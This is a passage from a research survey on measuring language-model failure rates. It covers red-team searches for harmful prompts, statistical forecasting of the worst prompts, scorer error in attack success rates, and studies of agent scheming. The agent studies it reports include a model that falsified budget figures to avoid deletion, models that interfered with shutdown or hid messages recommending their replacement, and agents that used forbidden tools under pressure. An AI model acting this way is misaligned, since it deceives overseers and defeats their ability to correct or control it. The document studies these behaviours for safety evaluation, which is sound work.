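where S is the scorer's rating and λ sets how much it counts. A new prompt that raises the chance of a harmful response from one in a billion to one in a million therefore earns a higher reward, even though the tested model has never visibly failed.

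Transluce used this method on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and found some that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The bound applies to one prompt at a time, but the trained prompt writer produces many. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025), a talk on Transluce's work, describes the aim as learning a whole distribution of situations that bring out a behavior. The prompt neighborhood is then the set of prompts that the prompt writer tends to produce. A low bound doesn't show that a prompt is safe, because the proposal model may produce failures that the tested model never would and miss the ones that the tested model does produce.

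### WeirdChat's patterns

In July 2026 Transluce published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of failures that automated searches had found. It describes more than 1,300 patterns of behavior in six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. All of the behaviors can occur in response to a single user message. Some are odd but harmless, such as answering an English question about ethics in Russian. Others are dangerous, and in one case a model encouraged a seriously ill user to commit suicide.

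The team searched in two ways. One method had access to the tested model's internals and gradually changed prompts until they came closer to producing a chosen behavior. The other generated prompts in bulk and tested them. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, scored each response by answering a list of yes-or-no questions about it.

Scorer errors matter more in a search than in an ordinary test, because a search tends to find whatever the scorer wrongly counts as a failure. With an early list of questions about self-harm, the scorer counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People therefore reviewed examples that the search had found, and a language model revised the questions until the scorer consistently agreed with the reviewers. The scorer, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six tested models, so it judged its own responses.

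Chowdhury and colleagues then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many more responses to estimate how often each behavior occurred. The rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. WeirdChat thus treats each group of similar prompts as one neighborhood, but a group includes only prompts that have already produced the behavior. The rate measures how reliably the behavior recurs on prompts like these, and it may be much lower on new prompts that fit the same description. The number of patterns isn't a failure rate either, because a longer search would probably have found more.

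### Searching for categories of query

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) test new prompts in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, a project that was part of a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic. They search for categories of query that lead a model to break written principles, such as that it should not be racist or encourage illegal behavior. An example category is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

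The method scores a category in four steps:

1. A language model writes a description of a category. Rahn and colleagues trained it on public conversations, including WildChat, so that it would propose kinds of query that people really send.
2. A second model writes many realistic queries that fit the description.
3. The tested model answers each query.
4. A scoring model rates how badly each response breaks the principle, and the average rating becomes the category's score. A filter also takes account of whether a query openly asks for bad behavior, because the team wanted failures that would surprise an innocent user.

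The team tried two ways of finding high-scoring categories. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the descriptions. The second keeps a pool of the queries with the worst responses so far and asks a strong language model what they have in common. The answer becomes a new category, and queries from related and random categories then help improve it. The second method tended to improve faster, especially when the team could run only a few queries.

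Rahn and colleagues applied both procedures to seven models and 12 principles. In every setting, both found categories with higher failure rates than a random search through natural categories did with the same number of queries. Some failures depended on an odd combination of features. For example, a question about the timeline of future technology was much more likely to produce claims that AI will rule humanity if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

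Here the neighborhood is every query that fits the description, weighted by how often the query-writing model produces it. This makes the result more useful for prediction than the failure rate on a single prompt found by searching. If one query in 100,000 fits a category and 30% of such queries fail, 10 million queries will produce about 30 failures. To make this prediction, the investigator still needs to know the category's share of real traffic. The investigator also has to count failures, because the score in this study measures the average severity of violations rather than how often they occur.

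A search for high scores also favors narrow categories. A category's score is a weighted average of its parts' scores, so at least one part scores at least as high as the whole. If the investigator keeps choosing the highest-scoring part, the category can shrink to a single query that almost nobody sends. Training the generators on natural conversations should limit this problem, and the procedures search only among descriptions of limited detail. But a developer who reads that a model fails half the time in some category should also check how many users send such queries.

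### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues try to predict how dangerous the worst prompts will be without finding them. They first estimate p(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for every prompt in a test set. The method uses even the small chances of failure on prompts where no failure has been observed.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

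−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Plotting −log(−log p) against log n turns this relationship into a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set to get C and k, then extend it to a larger number of prompts. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

In the invented example below, that factor is 0.75. The investigator has tested 1,000 prompts, so the last three rows are forecasts.

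| Prompts, n | −log Q(n) | Failure probability reached by one prompt in n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 158 |

Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no failures, but the forecast suggests that the worst prompt in a million fails about once in 158 attempts.

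Small probabilities of failure can also add up across prompts. If an attacker sends 1,000 different prompts that each fail 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is more than 99%. The attacker can therefore succeed without finding a prompt that works reliably.

The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model or people who find new uses for it. It also assumes that the highest probabilities follow a particular curve, and that the test set is large enough to reach the part of the distribution where they do. The line is fitted to only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can change its slope.

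Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each written by a language model. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the base versions from which Anthropic had developed them. To measure very small probabilities with little compute, they calculated the chance of one specific harmful sentence directly from the models' token probabilities, whereas a real test would have to count every harmful answer.

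The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

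In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled many responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key word from the harmful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they were also right about when the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. The probabilities in this test were large enough to measure with 100 to 500 samples per prompt, which may partly explain the better results. In all the experiments, the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, but forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would go far beyond anything they checked.

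### Found failures and frequency in use

The main objection to searching is that the failure rate on prompts chosen because they cause failures doesn't measure how often users will see them. People who search for failures largely accept this. Schwettmann concedes that learning which situations bring out a behavior doesn't show how likely those situations are in the real world, and Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content about 150 times as often on OpenAI's challenging prompts as in real traffic, so its rate on those prompts would be a very misleading estimate of how often users see such content.

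Defenders of searching can reply that a developer needs to know about a failure before measuring its frequency. Once a search has found a kind of prompt that leads a model to encourage suicide, the developer can look for similar prompts in its logs, or correct the behavior without first learning how common it is. Past traffic is also a poor predictor of what attackers will send, because they will concentrate on whatever prompt works once one of them publishes it. A prompt that is very rare today could then become common within days.

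This reply justifies the search, but the failure rate among the prompts it finds doesn't show how often failures occur. To estimate that, the investigator has to specify the distribution the prompts represent. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a distribution over prompts in advance and estimates the probability of severe behavior under it. On ten open-weight models, its estimates agreed closely with those from ordinary random sampling wherever the study compared the two, but it did not validate estimates for much rarer behavior. The result applies to the chosen distribution, which may not resemble real use.

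### When attack success rates can be compared

Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a scorer judges successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates can be used to compare models or attack methods only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities accurately.

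The first condition often fails because "attack" usually refers to a goal, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, and testers allow different numbers of attempts at each goal. For example, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. They generated one response per goal for the rival and 392 for their own method, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, then used a separate model to pick the most promising of the 392. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. Most of the difference could therefore come from the number of attempts.

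Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under nearly all settings. But the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tried simple repetition on 160 requests from another study, which had tested 17 methods of attack. That study reported a 31% success rate when a Llama 2 model answered each plain request once, and 88% for the best attack, which had about 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a high temperature and got 83%. They used a different scorer, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the sophisticated attack may have added little beyond repetition. Investigators who report a failure rate should therefore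 state which prompts they used, how many attempts each prompt received, and whether one success was enough.

Even with equal numbers of attempts, the prompts may not test what they are meant to test. The same 160 requests included ten that supposedly violated OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate the rules for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

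Errors by the scorer can also create a false difference between two models. If the scorer catches a share T of real failures and wrongly flags a share F of acceptable responses, the measured rate will on average be

T × R + F × (1 − R)

where R is the true rate. Suppose two models both fail half the time. The scorer catches 90% of one model's failures but also flags 30% of its acceptable responses, for a measured rate of 60%. For the other model, the shares are 76% and 16%, and the measured rate is 46%. The scorer is right about 80% of responses from both models, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

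False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a model fails 0.1% of the time and the scorer flags 1% of acceptable responses, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and roughly ten in eleven reported failures will be false. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and compared eight scorers on identical responses. Changing the scorer or its cutoff changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiments covered only two models and two kinds of attack.

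These problems matter less for someone who only wants to prove that a failure is possible, because a person can check the response by reading it and nobody has to compare the number of attempts with anyone else's. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this kind of red teaming from their criticism.

### What a clean test and a found failure prove

A test that finds no failures is evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how common failures would otherwise be. Kaur calculates it for tests of several sizes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research arm. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and readers can easily check it.

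Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The test has to distinguish a riskier model from a safer one that fails half as often. The table, converted from Kaur's figures, shows how many times more likely each result is for the model it favors than for the other.

| Failure rate of the riskier model | No failures in 520 prompts | Exactly one failure |
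|---|---|---|
| 1% | Favors the safer model by 13.7 | Favors the safer model by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | Favors the safer model by 3.7 | Favors the safer model by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | Favors the safer model by 1.3 | Favors the riskier model by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | Favors the safer model by 1.03 | Favors the riskier model by 1.9 |

If the riskier model fails 1% of the time, the clean result is strong evidence, because that model would fail about five of the 520 prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, both models would usually pass, so a clean result barely distinguishes them. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts.

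Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure when the riskier model's failure rate is above about 0.13%. This is correct about the strength of the evidence, but the two results don't always favor different models. Above about 0.27%, even a single failure favors the safer model, because the riskier one would probably have failed more often. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favors the riskier model only when the riskier model's rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

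A reproduced failure is strong evidence that the model can fail. If there is only a 1% chance of mistakenly finding a failure when the model can't fail, a reproduced failure favors "it can" over "it can't" by a factor of 100. When failures are rare, finding none in a test of any realistic size is almost no evidence either way. An investigator can therefore treat one failure as proof that a danger exists but as weak evidence about the rate.

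If a model fails on none of the 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, but only over the distribution that the prompts represent. Kaur stresses that this doesn't limit the failure rate in real use without a further assumption linking that distribution to real use. All the failures could come from a kind of prompt that is common among users but missing from the test. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

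An active search can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates, in which a search finds a failure in 90% of risky models and 10% of safe ones. Finding nothing then favors the safe model by a factor of nine. A test that has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence. But if the search instead finds failures in 85% of safe models, finding nothing favors the safe model by a factor of only 1.5, so a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a search informative.

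An investigator can easily exaggerate this evidence by counting every prompt in a search as a separate test. If a red teamer tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one in response to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. To learn how often such a campaign succeeds, the red teamer has to run it from the beginning several times on a model known to have the failure. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them.

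## The view that the effects of context should be reported instead of one rate

A failure rate measured on prompts from a search depends on how hard someone searched, and a rate measured on real use depends on who was using the model at the time. An investigator can partly avoid this dependence by running the same situations with and without one feature, such as a threat to replace the model, a sentence in the system prompt or a missing tool, and reporting how the rate changes.

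### The case for comparing rates

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at AISI argue for studying changes in the rate rather than absolute rates. They studied unsanctioned behavior, in which a model acts on its own in ways that break norms or go against what people intended. Their first tests typically produced none, so they rewrote each test until some appeared, which took between a couple of changes and about a dozen. The final rate therefore depends partly on how much the researchers rewrote the tests.

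GPT-5's results show that an overall rate can mean little in these conditions. The model failed in 678 of 7,557 runs, or 9%, but all the failures occurred in a single one of the 11 test environments, where it failed 30% of the time. That environment also had the most runs, so weighting all 11 equally would have lowered the overall rate to 2.7%.

A change in the rate can also help to separate explanations that fit the same absolute rate. Suppose a model interferes with 30% of attempts to shut it down. Researchers dispute what such results mean. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the test may be so contrived that it could push the model into almost anything. If the model interferes just as often when nothing threatens it, self-preservation becomes a poor explanation.

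The same problem affects comparisons between models. A model that rarely interferes with its shutdown may care less about surviving, or it may be less willing to meddle with any process people have set up. These explanations lead to different predictions about a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown. To tell them apart, Järviniemi and colleagues suggest checking whether the model interferes more when doing so would change the outcome.

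UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study for general readers, gives a simpler example. If a model stops deleting important messages once its instructions are clearer, the original instructions were probably ambiguous. If it deletes more of them when its goals conflict with those of the people in charge, misalignment becomes a more likely explanation.

### Twelve factors in 11 environments

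Järviniemi and colleagues pre-registered their study, recording their questions and methods before collecting the data. They tested 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The 11 environments were variations on six scenarios. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model fails if it doesn't send the email.

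The team varied 12 factors and called six of them strategic because they should matter to a model that pursues its own goals.

| Strategic factors | Other factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behavior |
| Whether that goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Whether the model faces replacement or another threat | Instructions on how to reason |
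| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether its reasoning is supposedly private | Name of the tag around its written reasoning |

For each run, the team set every factor at random, independently of the others, except that it left out a few factors in environments where they didn't fit. It collected 628,653 runs at a temperature of 1. GPT-5 judged each run against a written description of the unsanctioned action.

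Where an environment allowed for a goal conflict, 75% of the runs had one, because the team expected more failures in those runs. This choice raises the overall rate but needn't distort the comparison between runs with and without a conflict. For example, a model might fail in 6% of runs with a conflict and 2% of runs without one. Its overall rate would be 5% if three-quarters of the runs had a conflict and 3% if only a quarter did, but the two separate rates would stay the same.

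### Odds ratios and the logistic model

Järviniemi and colleagues measure effects with odds ratios. If a failure has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and 33% means odds of about one half. An odds ratio is the odds after a change divided by the odds before it. In their example, a rise in probability from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 33% to 50%.

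The team prefers the odds ratio to a difference in percentage points. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5 and the second by less than 1.2. However, the same odds ratio can correspond to very different numbers of failures.

| Failure rate | Failure rate after the odds double | Extra failures per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
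| 1% | 2.0% | 10 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 45 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 167 |
| 96% | 98.0% | 20 |

To estimate all the effects at once, the team fitted a logistic model, which uses the same curve as PromptEval:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

The number b sets the general level for one model in one environment, and each c is what one factor adds at its current setting. A change that adds c to the sum multiplies the odds by e^c, so adding 0.69 doubles them. When the team combined several models or environments, each pairing of a model with an environment had its own b, but all pairings shared the same twelve effects. The team could therefore analyze an environment where models fail constantly together with one where they rarely fail.

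The fitting method was Bayesian. It starts from a prior, an assumption about which effects are plausible, and revises it as data come in. The prior has little influence when there are many failures and many successes, but it matters more when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026)

 gives an extreme example from agents that operate software through its screen. In that study, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a target option about half the time normally and in 99% to 100% of runs when it was the default. The estimated odds ratio was 1,672, but the 95% interval ran from about 207 to 69,000, and the estimate depended partly on the prior. Rates near zero cause the same trouble, and they are common in safety tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left six of their 23 models out of one comparison because the results would have largely reflected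 the prior.

### What AISI found

Four factors had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between that goal and people's goals, telling the model to avoid misaligned behavior, and telling it to act independently or consult people. According to UK AISI, the first two each changed the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5. When either of them had a clear effect on a given model in a given environment, it raised the rate 92% of the time.

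The other strategic factors had less consistent effects. Threats and claims about private reasoning sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference on average, which is some evidence against these models carefully weighing consequences. But the comparison with goal conflicts isn't entirely fair, because the team often described this factor subtly and spent several paragraphs on goal conflicts.

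Extra irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. Minor rewording of the user's instructions had almost no effect, which agrees with the better studies of paraphrases. Changes relevant to the task, such as instructions on how serious a problem must be before the model reports it, had large effects.

For most models, strategic factors accounted for 30% to 70% of the behavior that the 12 factors could explain, and this share showed no clear trend as models became more capable. UK AISI concludes that earlier examples of models acting against people's wishes partly reflect genuine misalignment in those situations. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, saying their work gives no direct evidence on deeper questions about how models make decisions.

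The results for goal conflict support that caution. More capable models seemed more sensitive to it, and the effect was especially large in the newest Claude models. Much of this came from the scenario with the email about computer chips. Without a goal conflict, those models almost always sent the email. With one, they often asked the user to confirm first, which counted as a failure because the decision was urgent. The team thinks this may have been a reasonable response to a tense situation. When the team removed four environments where the model's intentions were ambiguous, including this one, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. The researchers could tell from the change in the rate that the conflict mattered, but they had to read the transcripts to see a harmless explanation for it.

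### When effects don't simply add

The logistic model assumes that a factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. If a deadline triples the odds and access to a certain tool quadruples them, the two together should multiply the odds by 12. The factors interact if their combined effect is larger or smaller than this.

In an invented example, a language model fails 1% of the time with neither feature, 3% with the deadline alone and 4% with the tool alone. The logistic model would predict about 11% with both. Suppose the actual rate is 60%, because the language model needs both a reason to take a shortcut and the means to do so. If an investigator tests all four combinations equally often and fits the logistic model without an interaction, they will estimate that the deadline multiplies the odds of failure by about 28. That estimate is wrong both with and without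 the tool, because the deadline multiplies the odds by about 3 without it and 36 with it.

An investigator can add a term for each pair of factors, but 12 factors make 66 pairs, and estimates for pairs are less certain because fewer runs contain each combination. Järviniemi and colleagues checked a few interactions involving whether the unsanctioned action would work and found nothing significant. They didn't search much further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects.

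Their check of the model's fit leaves room for doubt. They reran some configurations 30 times each to see how much of the behavior any model could predict from the settings. On average, a version of the model with extra factors for each environment explained about half of that predictable behavior. In many cases the 12 factors alone explained much less. Interactions between factors could account for some of the unexplained half.

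### An agent that depended on one tool

Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) found much sharper effects in *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*. They tested whether agents would scheme, meaning covertly pursue a goal that conflicts with what the people in charge want. In four realistic settings with strong incentives to scheme, the rates were close to zero. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which schemed in 3% of runs in one setting, where it noticed that deleting itself was the cheapest way to cut a budget and falsified figures in its summary for the user.

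The team then added short passages to the system prompt that encouraged the agent to act independently and pursue goals. A passage designed to provoke scheming raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate in the budget setting from 3% to 91%. Most passages from real products left the rates near zero, but one from the Comet web browser raised it to 59%. Hopman and colleagues used that combination for further tests because effects are hard to measure when a model almost never fails.

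Removing the agent's tool for editing files cut the rate from 59% to 7%, according to the team's fuller summary. The paper's abstract gives the reduced rate as 3%, but the summary lists 3% as the rate after a different change, removing the threat of deletion. But when the team removed all the tools, the rate was 63%.

A model that only adds effects does not explain these results well. If removing the editing tool takes the rate from 59% to 7%, removing the remaining tools must multiply the odds by about 23 to bring it to 63%. Removing those other tools from an agent that kept its editing tool would then raise the rate from 59% to 97%. That seems unlikely. More plausibly, the effect of each tool depends on the others. Other language models also reacted differently, with Grok 4 scheming less when it had tools.

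Oversight sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. Telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later could raise the rate by up to 25%. The agent's written reasoning suggests that the message made it notice the chance to edit the spreadsheet before then. If oversight raises the rate in some situations and lowers it in others, its average effect can be close to zero even though it matters in each.

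These results support the view that one rate is inadequate, because a low rate in one configuration was little evidence of a low rate in configurations that differed by a single tool or paragraph. For the same reason, they also count against reporting a simple table of effects.

### How pressure changes the rate

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) used many more scenarios. They built 400 tasks and varied whether the agent had a long-term goal, whether it was under pressure, how many hints it received and who was watching. They tested five models, all considerably older than current ones, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

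The models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs with every factor off. Pressure alone, such as a threat to end the agent's contract, added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81%. Hints affected some models much more than others. Replacing a light hint with a detailed one raised o1's rate from 71% to 98%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 63% to 69%. Monitoring the agent's actions but not its reasoning raised the rate by about five points in three of the models.

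The scheming rates of 22% to 32% with no goal or pressure are far above Hopman and colleagues' near-zero rates. One likely reason is that Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it during development. They also counted scheming in the agent's reasoning, even if the agent didn't act on it. They warn that their rates aren't estimates of how often agents scheme in real use.

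The scorer may also have raised the rates. In a comparison with human labels, it flagged 100% of the scheming runs, 83.03% of the runs it flagged were scheming, and its accuracy was also 83.03%. These figures are consistent only if it flagged every harmless run in the sample too. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that false alarms are rare, and they matter most when every factor is off.

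Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, studied pressure in more detail. They gave each agent a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it, one safe and one that it was told not to use because of serious consequences. The safe tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure about, for example, deadlines, money or its own replacement. An agent failed if it used the forbidden tool at any point. The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure.

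Averaged over 12 models, the failure rate rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% by the end of the messages. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly equal rates without pressure, 3.6% and 3.7%, but under pressure Claude's rose to 12.2% and Gemini's to 77.8%. Someone who chose between the two models using only the first figures would have missed this difference, which is a good argument for reporting the effects of context.

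However, the second figure also reflects extra opportunities to fail. The agent had up to 12 turns before any pressure and another 12 after each message. If an agent had an independent 3.7% chance of failing at each of the 13 stages, it would fail 39% of the time even if pressure had no effect. Gemini's rate was twice that and Claude's was much lower, so the two models clearly differ, but the design doesn't separate the effect of pressure from that of repeated attempts with a broken tool. For some models, more than 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered, though a neutral reminder might also have prompted some agents to try the other tool. A control group that received 12 neutral reminders would show whether the pressure itself had an effect.

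The table compares the effects of pressure or threats in the three studies of agents. The odds ratios are calculated from the published rates.

| Study | Change | Rate before | Rate after | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Pressure added, no long-term goal | 22–32% | 2–8.5 points higher | 1.1–1.6 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Up to 12 pressure messages | 18.6% | 46.9% | 3.9 |
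| Hopman and colleagues | Threat of deletion added | 3% | 59% | 47 |

The studies used different models, tasks and kinds of pressure, so their effects needn't be the same. But they don't show a general "effect of pressure", and an effect can depend on the test about as much as an absolute rate does.

### When someone needs an absolute number

A regulator can't use odds ratios alone to decide whether a model may be released. Doubling the odds of failure could raise the failure rate from one in a million conversations to two in a million, or from 33% to 50%. A hospital choosing between an AI system and its present procedure also needs to know how often each goes wrong.

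The effect of a context can be combined with a failure rate to estimate how many failures that context causes. Suppose a model fails in 0.01% of real conversations without time pressure, time pressure triples the odds of failure, and 5% of conversations involve time pressure. A million conversations would then include 95 failures without pressure and 15 with it. Eliminating the effect of pressure would prevent only 10 of these 110 failures. This calculation requires an estimate of the rate in real use, so it supports reporting effects alongside a rate. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend looking for the causes of behavior either instead of counting failures or in addition to it, so their recommendation is compatible with reporting both.

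Effects alone are more useful to an engineer, who needs to know what to change. If an instruction to consult people reliably halves the odds of a failure, adding it is probably worthwhile even when nobody knows the exact failure rate.

### Whether the effects hold in real use

The calculation above also assumes that pressure has the same effect in real conversations as in the test. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true. They had changed their environments to bring out unsanctioned behavior, and such artificial situations might lead a model to play a role. Some models' outputs also mentioned that the situation might be a test. In 30% of the runs that the team checked, Claude Opus 4.5's output stated that it was in a test or raised the possibility.

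A defender can reply that effects that recur across many environments are more likely to hold elsewhere. The two goal factors usually had effects in the same direction across models and environments, which would be surprising if each result were specific to one test. This is reasonable evidence of an effect's direction but weaker evidence of its size. One team also built all 11 environments, so they may share features that real use doesn't have.

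A developer could get a better check by taking real conversations, as in Deployment Simulation, adding or removing the urgency, and having the model respond to both versions. The other features would stay the same, and their mix would come from users rather than researchers. Comparing a log's urgent messages with its calm ones would be misleading, because people in a hurry may also ask for different things.

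### Which factors someone chose to vary

A table of effects covers only the factors that investigators thought to vary. AISI's twelve factors didn't include the names of the agent's tools. But when Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool in PropensityBench a harmless-sounding name, without changing its description or the warnings about it, o4-mini's failure rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Any factor that investigators don't vary stays at one setting, and readers may not notice that the results depend on it.

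UK AISI concedes that a different choice of factors might have changed the roughly equal split between strategic factors and the rest. The estimated effects of individual factors depend less on that choice. If the factors are set independently and don't interact strongly, adding a thirteenth to the study should leave the other twelve estimates about the same. A later team could therefore extend the table without starting again. The table also shows which factors were chosen, so a critic can point out a missing one.

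Reporting effects still requires a choice of weights, because an average effect depends on how much each environment counts. Järviniemi and colleagues gave less weight to environments that shared a scenario, so that three versions of one story wouldn't count as three separate stories. They call this reweighting "somewhat unprincipled" but think it better than weighting by the number of runs. Leaving out the four ambiguous environments is the same as giving them a weight of zero, and it removed much of the apparent effect of goal conflict in the more capable models.

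## Whether a longer history, another user or a clearer instruction makes a different situation

An investigator can measure how a longer history or a new instruction changes the failure rate without deciding whether it makes a different situation. Anyone who averages the results has to decide, because only inputs from the same situation belong in one average. The five views differ on which inputs count as the same situation. They range from the exact-input view, on which any change makes a new situation, to weighting by real use, which puts all conversations into one average.

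How to interpret a difference in failure rates depends on whether the inputs count as the same situation. Suppose a model fails in 2% of runs on one input and 20% on another. If the two inputs are the same situation, something irrelevant is affecting the model, which is a fault in itself. If they are different situations, the model may be right to respond differently, and each rate needs its own standard.

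### Three tests of sameness

An investigator could use any of three tests to decide whether two inputs are the same situation:

- On the meaning test, they are the same if the request means the same in both.
- On the expectation test, they are the same if a reasonable person who read both in full would expect the same response.
- On the duty test, they are the same if the change from one to the other should make no difference to what the model ought to do.

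Researchers who study paraphrases mostly use the meaning test. It is the easiest of the three to apply, but it covers only the request.

The expectation and duty tests can also give different results. If a child and a physics student both ask why the sky is blue, a reasonable person would expect a simpler answer for the child. But the model ought to give both a true explanation they can follow, so on the duty test the situation is the same. Two situations can also differ on the duty test but not on the expectation test. For example, a user who asks how much paracetamol is safe may have mentioned liver disease ten messages earlier. A reasonable person without medical training might expect the usual answer, while a pharmacist would know that the model ought to give a more careful one.

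The duty test needs a standard of right behavior, such as a developer's policy or the rules of a profession, and people can disagree about the standard. But the scorer also needs one to decide which responses are failures. An investigator who has written detailed scoring instructions has already defined much of this standard.

The three tests give these results for some common changes:

| Change | Meaning test | Expectation test | Duty test |
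|---|---|---|---|
| The facts of a task arrive over several messages instead of one | Same | Same | Same |
| A worried user asks for reassurance after a long, friendly chat instead of at the start | Same | Different | Same |
| A question about medicines follows a stated plan to self-treat a serious illness | Same | Different | Different |
| The model knows that the person asking a common health question is unusually vulnerable | Same | Different | Different |
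| An agent's instructions now say that shutdown takes priority over its task | Different | Different | Same |

The last row assumes that an agent ought always to accept being shut down.

### One request spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied the change in the first row. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarizing, and split each into pieces that together contained the same information. In one math problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, and four others supply the facts. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece in each message.

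The team compared these conversations with two single-message versions, one giving the original instruction and the other listing all the pieces. They tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each version, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Spreading the information over several messages lowered scores by 39% on average. Models given the list scored about 95% as high as they did with the original instruction, so the new wording explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the information over just two messages also lowered scores.

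Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. A model's 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points for the same instruction. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guess at missing facts and then rely on their own wrong answers.

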